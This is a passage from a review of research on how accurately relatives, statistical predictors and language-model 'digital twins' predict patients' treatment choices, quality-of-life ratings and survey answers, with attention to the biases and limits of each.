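In all four cases, the surrogates predicted patients' choices less accurately than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly everyone agrees. They prefer another statistic, AC1, which is 0.96 for the first choice, excellent agreement by that measure. AC1 is a reasonable way to describe how often patients would get what they wanted, but it is little help in judging whether the surrogates were needed, since a doctor who gave everyone the drug without asking would have matched slightly more patients' choices.

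Surrogates also rated how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice. Their average certainty fell from 8.4 out of 10 for the first choice to 7.5 for the last, while agreement fell from 96% to 49%. They were less sure about the harder question, but still much too confident. Some surrogates may have given their own choice instead of a prediction, because they heard the scenarios in exactly the same words as the patients.

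### Attempts to make surrogates more accurate

Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' treatment choices no more accurately than next of kin assigned by law, and that discussing treatment beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy.

The evidence on whether conversations improve accuracy is more mixed in the studies Clayton and colleagues collected. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs led by Sulmasy, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken about end-of-life care in detail. That difference would raise accuracy from 60% to about 74%. A smaller study led by Sulmasy in 1994 had results in the same direction. But two analyses of 2,750 pairs found no gain in accuracy. In one, surrogates were uncertain less often when the patient had discussed their preferences with someone, but they did not make fewer wrong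 predictions.

These studies compared people who had and hadn't talked, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. In the 1998 study, for instance, pairs with more education also did better. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites two of them to support the view that prior conversations don't improve prediction. Detailed conversations may still help, even if ordinary ones don't.

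Listening to the patient talk about values has slightly better support. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who heard the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who didn't. But the study was small, and average accuracy across the whole study was only 63%. Experience with the treatments themselves doesn't seem to help. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of predicting correctly compared with those who had none, perhaps because they drew on what they had seen happen to someone else.

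### What partners think they know

People have little reason to ask about their partner's end-of-life wishes if they believe they already know them. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey of people aged 50 and over to compare 667 respondents' beliefs about their partner's wishes with the partner's own answers. The questions covered 11 priorities for the last months of life, such as not being a burden or choosing where to die, and three medical treatments. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% of respondents gave exactly the right answer, but more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well.

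On average, respondents matched 5.1 of the 11 priorities exactly and got the general direction right for 8.6. They did best at predicting whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after a loss of capacity with little hope of recovery. On that question, 81% were right, 8.4% were wrong, and about one in ten said they had no idea. The 81% is less impressive because 94.6% of participants said they would refuse the treatment.

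Respondents who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they knew little. But 42% of respondents who felt well informed were wrong about how important it was to their partner to choose where to die. Couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case the true gap between confidence and knowledge is larger.

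### Surrogates' own views and their caution

Relatives make some of these errors by projecting their own views onto the patient. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 pairs of family members at a Saudi hospital to rank 47 statements about the end of life, once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would. People's predictions correlated at 0.68 with their own rankings and at 0.42 with their relative's. The correlation with their relative's rankings fell to 0.26 after adjustment for the predictor's own views. These are correlations across statements, so some of the remaining correlation could come from knowing what people in general care about. Spouses were the most confident surrogates, but siblings agreed more often about which outcomes would be acceptable (67%,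 compared with 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children).

People choose differently for a partner than for themselves, which projection can't explain. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) asked 12 older couples whether they would accept a burdensome treatment for a life-threatening illness, for themselves and for their partner, as its chance of success varied from 90% to 10%. Without the treatment, the patient would certainly die. If it failed, the patient would die, be bedbound or be left unaware, depending on the scenario. Participants accepted the treatment for their partner at a chance of success about 9 percentage points lower than they would accept for themselves. They also predicted their partner's choices less accurately when failure meant disability than when it meant death.

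The sample was tiny, and the team left one couple with unusual preferences out of the statistics, though including them didn't change the direction of the results. The study is useful because the team also interviewed the participants, who overwhelmingly said they had tried to follow their partner's wishes. When they were unsure what those were, they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more for someone else than for themselves, even when they predicted that the other person's preferences were like their own. So a surrogate can predict correctly and then decide otherwise, which a study that asks only for predictions would miss.

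### Should surrogates be predicting at all?

Whether the extra caution is a mistake depends on the standard. A wife who accepts a treatment that her husband would have refused has made the wrong choice under substituted judgment, but may have made the right one under best interests. UK legislation combines the two standards, according to Batteux and colleagues, and US states are moving towards best interests.

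Critics of substituted judgment argue that surrogates do it badly and often find it traumatic. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of people who had made decisions for a relative in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. Some ethicists would have the surrogate describe the patient's values and leave doctors to recommend a treatment. Others would give surrogates more freedom to follow their own judgment.

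Howard and colleagues reply that most patients want their family to decide, and that this preference is especially strong among African Americans, who more often suspect the health system of limiting their treatment. Having doctors make the prediction instead wouldn't help if they predict worse than relatives. Patients also tend to rank an accurate prediction above sparing their family stress. But Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which patients wanted relatives and physicians to have some input, rather than have the decision rest only on their own earlier preferences. Many patients probably want their wishes to count heavily without settling everything.

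### Predicting preferences from data

If relatives predict a patient's choices no better than a rule drawn from opinion polls, a better rule might be more accurate than relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues sketched such a rule, the *patient preference predictor*, in 2007, and the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in 2014. Its builders would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, education, values and treatment choices, and work out which characteristics go with which choices. A doctor would then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and condition and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a well-educated, 70-year-old Native American man with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that situation, he probably would too.

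Knowing more about patients doesn't always make predictions of their treatment choices more accurate, because a characteristic only helps if it changes the best guess for some of them. Suppose 63% of patients want resuscitation, so guessing yes for everyone is right 63% of the time. If 70% of the younger half and 56% of the older half want it, yes is still the best guess for both, so knowing a patient's age doesn't improve accuracy, though it does help the doctor judge how sure to be. If the figures are instead 80% and 46%, the best guess for the older half becomes no, and accuracy rises to 67%.

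In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) were the first to test a predictor trained by machine learning. Using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of the survey that Meier and colleagues used, they trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in health records, and a third on richer data about individual preferences. All three predicted whether people would want resuscitation more accurately than their partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

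Much of the models' advantage over partners seems to have come from always answering. Partners were right about 58% of the time, and many of the rest had answered that they didn't know, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study. In Meier and colleagues' overlapping sample, 27.3% of respondents were wrong about resuscitation. If 58% were right and 27% wrong, partners who gave an answer were right about 68% of the time, close to the best model. This estimate is rough because the two samples aren't identical and partners presumably held back in harder cases.

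In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting yes for everyone would have been more accurate than the partners' predictions and within about 7 percentage points of the best model. I think the result is encouraging for prediction from data, but it is a modest gain on one question and doesn't show that computers predict people's choices better than their spouses do in general.

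### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed further training a language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, social media and health records, and perhaps on the patient's answers to hypothetical treatment choices. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model about the decision at hand. Its predictions are supposed to be based on what the patient wrote and did, whereas a statistical predictor uses data from people who resemble the patient. The difference may be smaller in practice, because few people write about treatments such as ventilation in their emails. Where the records contain nothing relevant, the model would have to rely on its earlier training or on cues to the patient's age and background.

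Nobody can yet say how well this would work. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that their prototype is neither complete nor formally tested. They call Starke and colleagues' results promising, but those results came from models that used other machine-learning methods. They also argue by analogy from language models that predict people's non-medical attitudes. Critics reply that small changes in a prompt's politeness or wording can change a model's output. Earp and colleagues accept this, but answer that framing affects people too and that only experiments can settle whether models or people do better.

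Those experiments would face the same obstacle as the studies of relatives, because the patient can't confirm a prediction while incapacitated, may die, and may recover with different views. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest adding a harder test to the usual scenarios. Researchers would ask people who are close to losing capacity what they want, compare their answers with predictions made from earlier data, and ask them again if they recover.

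### Objections and replies

An objection about autonomy did most to inspire the personalised version. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the worry that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or social class. Training on personal records is meant to address this worry but may not do so fully. According to the podcast, demographic facts were the strongest predictors in Starke and colleagues' study, even though one of the models was also given people's stated values.

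Funer and Hempeler raise a deeper objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate predictor. They argue that predicting someone's preferences is not the same as that person making a decision, as they do when they write an advance directive. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a similar warning from an ethics committee that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish. Earp and colleagues largely agree. They hold that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and that a directive should take priority, so the predictor would be for patients who never wrote one. They still disagree, mostly because Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people write directives.

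Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a model could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. Because the person would have approved it, using the directive would be closer to relaying their answer than a prediction alone would be.

A predictor can be biased in two ways. It may be wrong about minority patients because it has too little data on them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. Better data collection could fix this. A predictor could also correctly predict preferences that injustice helped to form. Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned this pattern might correctly predict that a Black patient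 wants aggressive treatment, but more data would not show whether the patient would still want it if they trusted the hospital.

Howard and colleagues recommend involving all groups in a predictor's development and perhaps having an independent board oversee it. Human surrogates' errors can differ by race. In one study that Clayton and colleagues summarise, less advance planning was associated with Black surrogates predicting less treatment than patients wanted and white surrogates predicting more.

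Another concern is that a hospital could use a predictor to justify withholding expensive care, and families might have trouble disputing a percentage. The usual reply, that the surrogate would keep the final say, is convincing for two of the three roles Rid and Wendler described for a predictor: an aid to discussion, and a default that applies unless the surrogate objects. The third role is a stronger default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The family would then have to make a case against the prediction, which is the situation that worries people.

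### What experienced surrogates want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years about using a predictor of patients' treatment choices. Twenty-one would support its use if it made surrogates more accurate about what patients would choose. Several liked the idea of a starting point, and some said it would make them feel less alone with the decision. Of the five who didn't support it, two thought surrogates should choose what was medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. Five of the 26 worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny care, and one raised bias. The sample was small and recruited through clinicians, and nobody had a working predictor to try, so this is evidence of little more than acceptance in principle.

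Some participants thought a predictor would be useful for other people but not for them, because they already knew what the patient wanted. That confidence is common among the Swiss couples, so the surrogates who could benefit most from a predictor may be the least likely to ask for one. Confidence also protects surrogates from distress, so a predictor that contradicted them could improve the decision but leave them more distressed about it.

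Support was also conditional, as 24 of the 26 participants said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the prediction. Most patients in earlier studies wanted decisions to follow their own preferences, including their preferences about how others should decide for them. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance and that, if they can't agree, the patient should consider choosing a different surrogate.

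## Relatives and carers rating a patient's quality of life

Relatives also answer for patients who have no treatment decision to make. Doctors and researchers usually measure how illness and treatment affect a patient's body, mood and daily life with a *quality-of-life* questionnaire, which includes questions about pain, low mood, and whether the patient can still wash and dress. Many patients are too confused, ill or tired to fill one in. *Quality of life assessment by proxy* (Sneeuw, 2002) reports that in studies of older people, it is not unusual for more than a fifth of them, and half of nursing-home residents, to be unable or unwilling to take part. These are often the sickest people, so a study that leaves them out will make the illness look milder than it is.

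As in the studies of treatment choices, researchers test relatives on patients who can still answer, giving patient and relative the same questionnaire separately. Correlations across patients show whether relatives give lower ratings to patients who feel worse, and the difference between the two averages shows whether relatives rate too low or too high overall. Researchers often divide that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary, to compare questionnaires with different scales.

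### From walking to mood

Sneeuw and two colleagues reviewed 23 studies from 1991 to 2000 that compared patients' ratings of their own quality of life with ratings by relatives or carers. Relatives' ratings of physical functioning, such as walking, had a median correlation of 0.69 with the patients' own. In studies with more than 50 pairs, the median correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for physical matters and about 0.50 for mood, social life and thinking. *The Academic Medical Center Linear Disability Score for evaluation of physical reserve*, a study of 140 patients in intensive and coronary care, reports higher correlations, but they were also lower for mental health (0.68) than for physical health (0.80) or daily activities (0.86). These are *intraclass correlations*, which also fall when one side's ratings are consistently higher than the other's.

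Studies differ on how well relatives judge a patient's pain. In Sneeuw's review, agreement on pain was close to agreement on physical matters, perhaps because people in pain limp, wince and ask for tablets. *How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?* (Tol, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) found that it was closer to agreement on mood. In that study, 120 patients at a Dutch orthopaedic clinic, and the relative or friend who had come with each, filled in the EQ-5D. When the companions tried to answer as the patient would, kappa (with partial credit for near misses) was 0.60 for mobility, 0.39 for pain and 0.41 for anxiety and depression. It was only 0.38 for usual activities such as housework, perhaps because a partner can easily see the patient doing housework but not how much trouble they have with it.

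Some of these differences come from how the answers are spread. In a study of brain-cancer patients that Sneeuw describes, relatives matched the patient's exact answer about 68% of the time for both appetite loss and shortness of breath. The intraclass correlation was 0.60 for appetite loss but only 0.31 for shortness of breath, because no patient had chosen the worst option for shortness of breath. *Agreement between Patient and Proxy Assessments of Quality of Life* reports a more extreme case among people whose thinking was impaired by damaged blood vessels, with 96% raw agreement on self-care but a kappa of −0.03.

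Noise also lowers the correlations, because neither patients nor relatives would give exactly the same ratings twice. Sneeuw calculates that if both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.80, the median correlation of 0.56 across all topics would be 0.70 without the noise.

Sneeuw concludes that relatives are reasonably accurate, partly because they choose the patient's own option or the one next to it in 75% to 95% of cases. This test is lenient because most patients report few problems. On a question with four options, a relative who always picked the second-mildest would be within one step of every patient except those who chose the worst, and would have scored 100% on the breathing question.

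### Why relatives give worse ratings

Relatives tend to rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients do, by a median of about 0.2 standard deviations in Sneeuw's review. There are exceptions, such as the intensive-care study, where the two averages were almost identical. In dementia the gap is usually larger, and it seems to widen as the disease progresses. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 dementia studies and found that when proxies gave their own view, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations for mild dementia, 0.74 for moderate and 1.28 for severe, though the last figure is based on only four comparisons.

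Patients and carers may judge the patient's quality of life against different standards. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with others their age, while carers compared them with how they used to be. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes a Dutch study in which care staff and family agreed little, possibly because staff were comparing each resident with the other residents. A nurse and a daughter could therefore give the same woman different scores without either misjudging her. Patients' own answers can also be misleading, since some people play down their symptoms to avoid being a burden.

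Proxies who are closer to the patient seem to make smaller errors, according to research cited in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026). But closeness may matter less than one would expect. Sneeuw found only two studies that compared relatives and physicians as proxies for the same patients, and the differences were minimal. In one of them, on people having chemotherapy, the physicians' ratings detected changes in physical fitness and overall health over three months more efficiently than the patients' own ratings did, but were worse at detecting changes in pain and social life.

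The people closest to a patient are often the most worn out by caring for them. Sneeuw cites a study of severely impaired patients in which relatives' ratings of the patients' mental and social state reflected the relatives' distress and burden more than the patients' condition. In *Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia*, carers with more symptoms of depression gave patients lower ratings (a correlation of −0.30). This correlation is weaker evidence of bias, because caring for someone who is doing badly is itself depressing.

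The same study compared carers' ratings of their own lives with the ratings they thought the patient would give. The correlation was 0.15 for mood and about zero for memory, but close to 0.5 for family, friends and marriage. If carers had been projecting their own ratings onto the patient on every question, all the correlations would have been high. A husband and wife have the same marriage and many of the same friends, so the carer's own rating is reasonable evidence of the patient's on those questions.

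### "How do you rate her?" and "How would she rate herself?"

In 2005 the health researchers Pickard and Knight proposed measuring a proxy's own view of the patient separately from the proxy's guess at the patient's answer. They called the difference between the two the *intra-proxy gap*, and the difference between a proxy's answer and the patient's the *inter-rater gap*.

Engel and colleagues' review is the dementia meta-analysis mentioned earlier, in which the gap between carers' and patients' ratings was about half as large when carers were asked to answer as the patient would. However, it compares different studies, which often used different questionnaires. More than half of the comparisons for that instruction came from DEMQOL, a dementia questionnaire that always uses it, and on DEMQOL's total score carers rated patients' quality of life slightly higher than the patients did. On the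 most common questionnaire, the QOL-AD, the gap was practically the same under both instructions (4.2 and 4.3 points).

Studies that give both instructions to the same proxies are more convincing. Engel and colleagues found two such studies in dementia, by Bosboom and colleagues (2012) and Leontjevas and colleagues (2016). In Tol and colleagues' study of orthopaedic patients, none of whom had signs of cognitive impairment, each companion answered both versions in random order. Higher scores mean better quality of life.

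| Study | Questionnaire | Patient's own score | "How would they rate themselves?" | "How do you rate them?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom and colleagues | QOL-AD | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Leontjevas and colleagues | EQ-5D | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Tol and colleagues | EQ-5D | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When proxies were asked to answer as the patient would, the gap between their ratings and the patients' own shrank by about half in the two dementia studies and by less than a third in the orthopaedic clinic study. In all three, proxies still rated quality of life lower than the patients did.

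There is less evidence that the instruction helps proxies tell one patient from another. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66 in Tol and colleagues' study and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the dementia review, but the margins of error overlap both times. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* tested a questionnaire for Australian aged care. Agreement on the overall score was better when proxies were asked to answer as the person would. Agreement on the separate topics, such as mobility and social connections, was poor under both instructions, but generally better when proxies gave their own view.

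Proxies may also not follow the instruction. Dagne and colleagues cite studies in which proxies switched from one point of view to the other unless someone reminded them. Dagne and colleagues also asked carers, in a small online survey, which approach was more helpful when talking to health professionals. Of 29 carers answering about pain in dementia, 11 preferred to imagine themselves in the patient's shoes, seven preferred to give their own view and ten said either would do. Some felt that they could describe only what they saw and anything else was guesswork. One carer of a person with multiple sclerosis thought the first option meant imagining themselves in the doctor's shoes.

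### A substitute or a second opinion

The right instruction for a proxy depends on how the researcher will use the answer. A *substitute* replaces a missing answer from the patient, so it should be as close as possible to what the patient would have said. A *second opinion* is recorded under the proxy's name, next to the patient's answer if there is one, and can be useful because it differs. If a man reports no trouble walking and his wife reports that he has fallen twice this month, his doctor needs to hear both. Dagne and colleagues suggest asking for the patient's likely answer when a clinical trial needs substitutes, and for the proxy's own view when it wants second opinions.

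Lapin and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency both discourage proxy answers, especially about symptoms that only the patient can feel. The European agency's guidance on cancer trials makes an exception when a proxy is the only way to get the information. The FDA suggests instead having observers report behaviour that may indicate pain, but not how intense the pain is. Lapin and colleagues object that researchers who followed only this advice could not measure how life feels to people who can't speak for themselves.

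Under their own checklist, researchers should decide before a study starts when a proxy's answer may replace a patient's, and justify that decision. They should also try to keep the same proxy throughout, report patients' and proxies' answers separately, and consider checking whether the results hold up without the proxies. Some questionnaires have stricter rules. DEMQOL's developers say researchers should not replace a missing patient score with a carer's, though there is a published method for converting one into the other.

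Regulators count someone as a proxy only if they answer as if they were the patient. However, according to Dagne and colleagues, EuroQol, the organisation behind the EQ-5D, now provides only the proxy version that asks for the proxy's own view. Researchers who want proxies to answer as the patient, the version Tol and colleagues had recommended, need permission to change the wording.

A questionnaire can also ask for both the proxy's own opinion and what the proxy thinks the person would say. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* describes one with a separate answer for each. Proxies found it more acceptable, including for questions about feelings. A daughter can then record that her mother would say she feels safe at home and that she herself disagrees, instead of having to choose one answer.

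### Correcting the average and correcting one answer

If relatives are known to rate patients as worse off than they are, researchers can adjust the ratings. For example, if earlier comparisons showed that relatives overrate pain by an average of 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale, a researcher could subtract 1.5 from relatives' ratings of four new patients.

| Patient | Own rating | Relative's rating | Corrected rating |
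|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

Subtracting 1.5 points from every rating corrects the average but leaves all four ratings wrong, including those from the relatives of B and D, which had been exactly right. The average size of the error is 1.5 points both before and after. The subtraction would have fixed all four ratings if every relative had overrated pain by exactly 1.5 points, but their errors differed, and there is no way to tell from a relative's rating how large that relative's error is.

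Sneeuw's study of stroke survivors gives an idea of the sizes involved. In 228 pairs, relatives' scores for the effects of illness were 3.6 points too high on average, and the standard deviation of the differences was 8.2. For one patient, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is therefore

$$\sqrt{3.6^2 + 8.2^2} \approx 9.0$$

and subtracting 3.6 reduces it only to 8.2. In an average over 100 patients, the individual errors largely cancel, because their contribution shrinks by the square root of 100, to 0.82. The same subtraction then reduces the typical error from about 3.7 points to 0.8, provided that the relatives' errors are independent and the bias is the same in the new group.

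Relatives exaggerated more when the patient was more disabled, so Sneeuw used the 228 pairs to work out an equation that predicts a patient's score from the relative's score and the patient's degree of disability. For the 108 patients in the study who couldn't answer, the equation lowered the average from 36.0 to 30.0, whereas subtracting 3.6 would have given 32.4.

Nobody can check the estimate of 30.0, since the equation comes from patients who could answer, and those who can't may differ from them in ways that are hard to predict. *Neurocognitive impairment and patient-proxy agreement on health-related quality of life evaluations* studied 500 brain-tumour patients and their proxies. Agreement ranged across topics from 0.23 to 0.81 for patients with cognitive impairment and from 0.38 to 0.73 for those without it.

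Even uncorrected proxy ratings can be better than none. The 329 stroke patients who could answer had an average score of 18.6. Adding relatives' uncorrected scores for the other 108 raises the average to 22.9, and adding the corrected scores raises it to about 21.4. If the corrected figure is right, the average is 1.5 points too high with the uncorrected scores and 2.8 points too low with those patients left out.

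A comparison between two treatments may need no correction, because a bias that is the same in both groups cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Sneeuw cites two lung-cancer trials with more than 700 patients in which physicians' ratings of eleven symptoms led to similar conclusions about the treatments as the patients' own ratings. The bias doesn't cancel if one group relies on proxies more than the other. This was a risk in the stroke study, where patients with larger strokes more often needed someone to answer for them. Their quality of life could have looked worse partly because relatives gave more negative ratings.

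## Digital twins tested against the people they copy

To answer for someone, a language model can draw only on what it is given in writing and what it learned about people in general during training. To make a digital twin, researchers usually leave the model unchanged and put a record of the person into its *context*, the text the model reads before it answers. The record may be an interview transcript, a set of questionnaire answers, or the person's posted reviews of films or restaurants. The researchers then add a new question and an instruction to answer as this person would. Some researchers instead *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on people's answers.

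### Early results

Two early projects made digital twins look promising. Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as often as people repeated their own answers. (The 92% mentioned earlier is for the best of Park and colleagues' prompted simulations.) The second project, Twin-2K-500, is a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each. Its twins scored 72% on questions the researchers had left out of the record, or 88% of what people scored against their own earlier answers.

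These ratios don't show how much the twins learned from the records. In Park and colleagues' data, giving everyone the most common answer reached 75% of human consistency. The first test of Twin-2K-500 didn't compare its twins with twins given only demographic facts. Its twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that people showed. Both projects relied on well-known surveys and experiments, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Two-hour interviews can cover the same subjects as the test questions. Peng and colleagues couldn't check how much the two overlapped in this case, because Park and colleagues' data are not public.

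### The Columbia study

Peng and colleagues, nearly all at Columbia University, invited the people in Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 further studies between April and June 2025. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and taxes. In all, 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. The researchers registered the studies in advance, along with 164 outcomes such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

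Each twin's record held one person's answers to about 500 questions, which took an average of 145 minutes to answer. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and 14 demographic facts, including party and political ideology. The researchers gave the model this record and the new questionnaire, worded exactly as that person had seen it. They then compared the twin's answers with the person's.

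The researchers also ran the same questions with only the person's demographic facts, and with no information about the person at all. Accuracy is the distance-based score described earlier, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
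| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record cut the average error from 26.6% of the scale to 25.2%. The demographic facts alone accounted for most of that reduction, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Accuracy with the full record was slightly higher than the 72% in the first test of Twin-2K-500, which used the same kind of measure. The twins look less impressive here because this test included baselines.

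The correlations are more encouraging. The twins' answers correlated positively with people's on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the full record clearly helped. But the average correlation was only 0.197, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. It was even lower on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others and on political questions, which is a bad sign for AI predictions of how a citizen would vote. The model with no personal data had a correlation above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

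Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions. A twin can score well on that measure by giving the answer most people would give, so the two figures can't be compared.

### Why the ranking improved and the accuracy didn't

The earlier formula for the error from projection, $w^2 - 2w\rho + 1$, also explains why the full record raised the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Suppose the twins' average answer is right, and let $w$ now be the spread of their answers relative to people's, and $\rho$ the correlation across people. Giving everyone the average answer again produces an error of 1. With a correlation of 0.197, the smallest possible error is 0.96, which the twins reach only if their answers are spread about a fifth as widely as people's. Even then, the typical error (the square root) falls by just 2%. If the twins' answers are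 spread half as widely as people's, the error is 1.05, which is worse than giving everyone the average answer. The correlation is 0.197 in all these cases because it depends on whether the twins' answers differ in the right direction, not on the size of the differences. The study measured plain distances, not squared ones, so these figures are only a guide.

The record improves accuracy when the correlation is high. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907. The average error fell by about 14%, though Peng and colleagues describe the accuracy as virtually unchanged.

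An assistant that fills in a form for Ana has to predict her own answer, not just how it compares with other residents' answers. Digital twins given a person's full record were barely more accurate at this than twins given only age, income and politics.

### Answers pulled towards the model prior

Peng and colleagues then looked for systematic differences between the twins and people. They describe five distortions, which they call insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. This analysis was exploratory, since they hadn't registered any hypotheses about how the twins would fail.

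Insufficient individuation here means that the twins stayed too close to the model prior, the answers the model gave with no personal data. On average, the answers of twins with the full record differed from the model prior by 17.5% of the scale and from the answers of the people they were meant to copy by 25.2%. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins' low variation is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. A careful forecaster who knows little about someone should stay close to the average, and by the formula above, twins with a correlation of 0.197 should vary much less than people do. Low variation is mainly a problem for anyone who uses the twins' answers to gauge public opinion, because they will see less disagreement than there is. It would also be a problem on Habermolt, a platform where agents join discussions for absent users,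 if the agents all sounded alike.

The twins also cluster around the wrong average, which is a more serious problem. Their average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose residents rate the closure of Mill Street at 4 out of 7 on average, and the model's usual answer is 6. Twins pulled towards 6 will overstate most residents' support, and adding more twins won't remove the error. Peng and colleagues roughly estimate that the twins' averages were about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

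When the full record moved the twins away from the model prior, it often moved them towards a demographic type. Their answers differed by only 13.2% of the scale from those of twins given only demographic facts. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the full record contains the same facts and the same model read both. But one of the 19 studies, on fees and surcharges, found clearer evidence of stereotyping. Among both people and twins, liberals supported price regulation more than conservatives did, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. The rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 shows that the twins also made some use of the rest of the record.

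### Who gets a less accurate twin

Peng and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from its human's demographics. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.

One suggested reason why twins match educated and moderate people better is that these people may be better represented in the text that language models learn from. The pull towards the model prior may also contribute, because a twin that stays near the middle will usually be closer to someone with moderate opinions than to someone with strong ones, however much it knows about either. More text by people on low incomes would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

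If assistants made the same pattern of errors when answering a city consultation, poorer residents would have as many forms submitted in their names as richer residents, but fewer of those forms would reflect their views.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, also found uneven errors when it compared surveys of digital twins with its own polls in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and that their errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These are errors in a group's overall results, whereas the Columbia study measured errors about each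 person. Twins could be no less accurate for the average Republican than for other people and still produce a misleading total for Republicans if their errors all went in the same direction.

### Opinions and knowledge that come from the model

Some of the Columbia twins' errors showed consistent leanings. Compared with the people they copied, the twins more often answered that other people are fair and can be trusted, and they were more favourable to regulating fees and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. Peng and colleagues call this leaning pro-human. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, a leaning the paper calls pro-technology. A twin with a pro-technology leaning would be a particularly poor choice to answer a consultation about the use of AI.

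A longer record might make such a bias worse. DAPLab, a Columbia research group that includes some of the same researchers, reports that richer descriptions of the people being simulated led to more progressive answers, an effect it calls a "blue-shift". Whether more information brings the answers closer to the person's own depends on what the model associates with the details.

The twins also got too many answers right. They were far more accurate than the people they copied about fees and surcharges, and they did better on numeracy questions. If Ana doesn't know what a permit costs, a twin that uses the correct price may give an answer she would agree with after looking up the price, but it won't be the answer she would give now.

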